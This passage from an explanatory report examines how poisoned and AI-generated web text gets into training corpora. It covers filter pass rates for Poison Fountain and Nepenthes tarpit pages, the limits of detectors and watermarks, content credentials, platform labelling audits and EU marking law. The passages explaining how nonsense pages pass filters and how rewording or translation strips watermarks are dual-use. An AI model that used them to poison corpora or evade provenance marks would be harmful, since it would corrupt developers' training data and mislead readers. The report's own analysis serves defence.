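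For code, the filters made almost no difference. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a public code corpus, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Of the poisoned files the researchers had checked, 66.5% had a defect before filtering, compared with 65.2% of those that passed the filters.

Three pipelines for web text gave more varied results.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
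|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The random pages did badly partly because only 28.1% of them were in English. The pipelines removed much of the poisoned text, but mostly under the rule that words should contain letters. Much of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate.

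Text doesn't need to make sense to pass a filter. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. It uses a Markov chain, a much simpler method than a language model, which picks each word based on the few words before it. Zhang and colleagues found a Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a downloadable training corpus. The page contains a passage about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

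The team searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents for 36 pages that Common Crawl was known to have captured. A single page among so many can't noticeably change a model, though the researchers didn't train one to test this. Still, a page with no meaning passed every filter, so the filters are unlikely to catch one wrong date in a sensible article.

Formatting affected whether pages passed the filters far more than meaning did. When the researchers rebuilt another tarpit's pages with their own text, FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of them, but it kept only 16.4% when the paragraphs had no punctuation at the end.

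Developers could add a fact-checking language model. Zhang and colleagues had six models look for defects in Poison Fountain's documents, using the same instructions as the human checkers. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. A checker with web search might do better on well-covered subjects, but in a data void it could find the false page itself and treat it as confirmation, as Google's AI Overview did with the fictional oil company.

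### Removing AI-written pages

A developer could instead try to remove everything AI wrote. Suppose AI wrote 240 of the 1,000 pages in a crawl, about the share Visokay and colleagues estimate for the public web. A detector catches 90% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 240 | 760 |
| Removed | 216 | 8 |
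| Left | 24 | 752 |

AI text falls from 24% of the corpus to about 3%, but the filter also removes eight human pages. The trade-off is worse with real detectors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites two tests of Binoculars, a widely used open detector. When set to flag only 1% of human text, Binoculars missed 27% of AI text in one test and 42% in the other. At those rates, AI text would still make up about 8% to 12% of the filtered corpus.

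A whole site is easier to judge than a single page. Researchers He and Govindan combined scores from the detector Binoculars for 15 pages from each site. In their tests, this method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-written ones. But only about 9% of the sites they sampled from Common Crawl had 15 suitable English pages. Open detectors also miss text from the newest models, and the team calculates that a commercial detector would cost over 300 times as much. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the non-English AI text in a multilingual benchmark.

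Even a perfect detector would remove accurate AI text and keep false human text. If 2% of AI pages and 2% of human pages contain a false claim, the example starts with 20 false pages in 1,000 and ends with about 16 in 776, which is still 2%. The developer also loses about 212 accurate AI pages. If instead 10% of AI pages contain a false claim, filtering cuts the overall share of false pages from 3.9% to 2.2%. In both cases, the detector would probably keep a chatbot's false claim that a person has reworded.

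Another approach leaves AI text in the corpus but changes how the model learns from it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, start from the observation that a model finds its own writing unusually predictable. Ordinary training adjusts the model after every word according to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct word. Their method skips the easy words:

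loss = −log *p* if *p* is at most 0.9, and 0 if *p* is higher

The threshold can vary. In the team's experiments, models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. The method helps prevent the loss of rare content, but it doesn't target false claims. An invented name or date is usually hard to predict, so the model would still learn from it while skipping the predictable words around it.

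### How a text watermark works

Detectors estimate from a text's style whether a model wrote it. A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into a model's output so that software with the right key can recognise that output later.

In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary before each new word. A fraction γ of the words become "green", and the model gets a small push towards them. There are usually several good ways to continue a sentence, so a reader notices nothing. The checking software repeats the division at every word, counts the green words and calculates:

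z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of words (strictly, tokens) and *g* is the number of green ones. Text without the watermark should have about γ*T* green words, and *z* is how many standard deviations *g* is above that.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time and a 200-word passage has 130 green words. Chance would give about 100, so:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

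Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. Out of a billion human-written pages, a cut-off of 4 would in theory wrongly flag roughly 30,000, while a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10 million.

The test needs enough text. A 20-word answer with 13 green words has the same share of green words as the longer passage, but its *z* is only 1.3, and more than one in ten unmarked answers would score at least as high by chance. The answer "Yes, an egg can be melted" is even shorter, at six words. Pasting a marked passage into a longer human-written article can also hide the watermark. If the 200-word passage is part of a 2,000-word article, *z* for the whole article is again about 1.3, so the software may miss the watermark unless it checks each section separately.

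Watermarking also needs text that can be worded in more than one way. A transcript has to match the recording, and a reference has to give the authors' real names, so the model can't switch to green words without making mistakes. Several of the errors that spread most easily occur in these kinds of text.

Rewording weakens the signal quickly because each word's colour depends on the word before it. If someone replaces half the words at random, only about a quarter of the original pairs survive. The number of extra green words falls from 30 to about 7 or 8, and *z* falls to roughly 1. Translation replaces every word. Some newer watermarks are harder to remove, but none can survive if a person reads the claim and writes it from memory.

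### Which models carry a mark

Google's watermark, SynthID, is a pattern in the pixels of an image. In text, SynthID chooses each word from a set of candidates through several rounds of elimination, using a secret function to pick the winners. The checking software later tests whether words favored by that function appear unusually often. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google works with on such tools.

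Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that models launched in the EU since 2 August mark their output from the first day, and the company has been adding marks to older ones. Anthropic's table of three kinds of marking lists all three for most models, but only one for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also warns that text from Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* calls the policy narrower than the news coverage suggested.

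Many other models don't watermark their output. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually leave out the watermarking software. No one can now add a watermark to the text that people copied from chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and Common Crawl's old snapshots will always contain that text.

A watermark can also appear on text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release could be marked even if a press officer asks Claude only to tidy or translate it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the mark as evidence that Claude was used on the text at some point, not that Claude wrote it. When a chatbot polished a commentary by Maxim Topaz, it added one fake reference. A watermark would have flagged the whole commentary without identifying the fake reference.

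### Content credentials

Images, video and audio can carry a more detailed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for content credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

The system works in a few steps:

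1. A camera or AI image generator creates a file and writes a manifest, for example that a certain model made the image at a certain time.
2. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and puts it in the manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links that key to the maker's name.
4. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. If both match, nobody has changed the file or the manifest since the maker signed it.

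Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, so a photographer can now also offer evidence that a picture is a photograph.

The manifest is usually separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and most uploads and format conversions remove it. A viewer therefore can't conclude anything from a missing manifest. The file may be old, its maker may not use the standard, or a website may have deleted the record.

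*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that manifests, which are signed statements, support provenance checks but don't establish factual accuracy. For example, GPT-4o's cheerful caption for the photo of used syringes could have had a valid manifest.

### What platforms do with the records

Social networks are a good place to test provenance records, because people constantly upload files there that should have them. In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms on 21 September 2026, and checked for an automatic AI label a day later. They cite an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which used content from Google, Meta and OpenAI models.

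| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a signal that free tools could read, so most of the uploads that went unlabelled contained one. TikTok and YouTube, for instance, missed files from OpenAI that had both content credentials and a SynthID watermark. Instagram's large apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the two tests used different files and, with 17 uploads, each one changes the result by about six percentage points.

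The team then downloaded its posts where it could. Most of the original provenance records were gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect had generally survived, presumably because a watermark is part of the picture. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file.

Platforms labelled ordinary posts less often than the test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts by hand, most of them from searches on subjects such as floods and politics. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes on these subjects (realistic AI or edited images that could pass as genuine). In 2025, platforms had left labelling mainly to users. In June, the group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results and on less than a quarter on Instagram. Creators had added most of these labels. In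 an August follow-up on accounts that mass-produce AI videos, the group found that TikTok itself had labelled 1% of posts.

False labels are a smaller problem but hard to fix. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a label that wrongly marks human work as AI-generated. Labels may also mislead people about accuracy. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims made with AI, and more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

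### The EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and that grace period has now ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that the duty doesn't apply to older content.

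The delay never applied to the separate duty to add visible labels, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but only if there was no human review or editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). An agency whose employee approves each AI-written post before publication may therefore not need a label, even if the employee misses something the AI invented. People acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt.

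Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The list doesn't include xAI, which produces Grokipedia, or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The law still applies to both companies in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

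The code could make errors easier to trace. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that the code encourages companies to record which AI system made or changed an item, when, and what kind of change it was. But PPC Land points out that the code uses "encouraged" for measures that are optional.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts duties on the companies that make and publish AI content. It doesn't require search engines to check a page for marks before quoting it, or developers to check before training on it. California's AI Transparency Act is narrower because its marking rules cover images, video and audio but not text.

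### Records for training data

The simplest provenance record for a web page is the date a crawler captured it. Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2022 contain almost no chatbot text, which is why He and Govindan could use pages from 2014 as examples of human writing. The date shown on a page is less trustworthy because a site can backdate an article but can't insert it into an old snapshot.

A model trained only on such snapshots would know nothing about later events. It would also learn many errors, because by then bots had written most of the Cebuano Wikipedia, older speech recognisers had added many transcripts to the web, and people had published their own hoaxes and mistakes. Old snapshots are more useful as a protected share of real text within a corpus than as the whole corpus. The experiments on model collapse found such a share very valuable.

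For newer text, a corpus can keep each document's address and capture time. FineWeb does, which let Zhang and colleagues match the Nepenthes page to its Common Crawl capture, to the second. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so a search for known text would never find all of its output. A developer could instead delete everything captured from its address. Public posts would give developers only some of the addresses they need to block. In Common Crawl, the team found 564 different documents from three sources that people had disclosed on Reddit. It found another 4,353 from two sites that no post in its Reddit data had disclosed, both run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine.

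The law requires much less detail. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and any synthetic data the developer used. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a description of their datasets, including when they collected the data and whether they used synthetic data. Both laws deal mainly with synthetic data that developers make or use on purpose, not with AI-generated pages that happen to be in a crawl.

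These summaries could show that a developer had scraped Quora, but not whether the corpus included the page about melting eggs. An outside researcher would need a searchable corpus, or at least a list of web addresses and capture times, to check.

### Which errors the tools could have stopped

Most errors in the earlier cases would have passed at least one of these tools, and some would have passed all of them.

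| Error | Most useful tool | Step where it could act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted egg on Quora | An AI label in the page's code | Search ranking | Correct AI answers would have the same label |
| Claude Shannon's invented paper | A fact-check label, which the page already had | Writing the answer | Nothing required Bing or Bard to use it |
| Fictional oil company | AI detection across the whole site | Indexing | Real companies also use AI website builders |
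| Bixonimania | None of those covered here | None | People invented the disease |
| Citations to nonexistent papers | A reference checker | Before publication | Software also flags many real references |
| Instagram's titles | A field that marks titles as machine-written | Creating the metadata | The field wouldn't show which titles were wrong |
| Wrong species names in captions | A record of the captioning model | Preparing training data | Someone has to discover the model's mistake first |
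| Greenlandic articles | A translation tag in the page history | Corpus filtering | Text pasted from a translator has no tag |

The Shannon page is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that better labels will solve the problem, because its fact-check label gave more information than any watermark or manifest could.

Provenance records are more helpful once someone has found an error. Suppose researchers discover that one version of a captioning model regularly confuses two species of arum. If every caption has a record of the model version that produced it, a developer can find all the captions from that version and replace them. Without the record, the developer has to recheck the whole collection or leave the mistakes in.

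### Getting a correction to every copy

A website owner who corrects a false page has no list of the sites, indexes and corpora that copied it, so the owner can't notify all of them of the correction. Content credentials don't provide such a list. A manifest can list the earlier files used in an edited picture, so people can trace a copy back to its source, but the source doesn't record later copies.

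Correcting copies one at a time is unreliable even if most site owners cooperate. If ten sites carry a false claim and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within a month, the chance that all ten do so is:

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

On average, two false copies remain. Better pages will probably outrank them if the subject is popular, but in a data void either one could be enough to produce a false answer.

Parts of a better system already exist. Search engines revisit pages and eventually pick up corrections, although Doubao was still citing articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol four days after they were deleted. Scientific publishers can attach a retraction notice to an article's DOI, and databases that use the DOI can display the notice. This works because the article has a permanent identifier that other systems store. An ordinary web page has only its address, which sites rarely keep when they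 copy a sentence from the page.

A fuller system would need an identifier that stays with each item when someone copies it, a public list of signed corrections, and software that checks the list before quoting or training on the item. Without the signatures, a company could "correct" accurate criticism of itself. Someone would also have to settle disputes, which is much harder than recording where a file came from.

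Developers could protect future models by checking such a list before each training run. A model that had already learned the error would keep it until its developer retrained or edited the model, though an AI search tool could still retrieve the correction and use it in an answer. Identifiers would not help with a claim that someone had restated from memory in new words, because nothing would connect the new sentence to the original.
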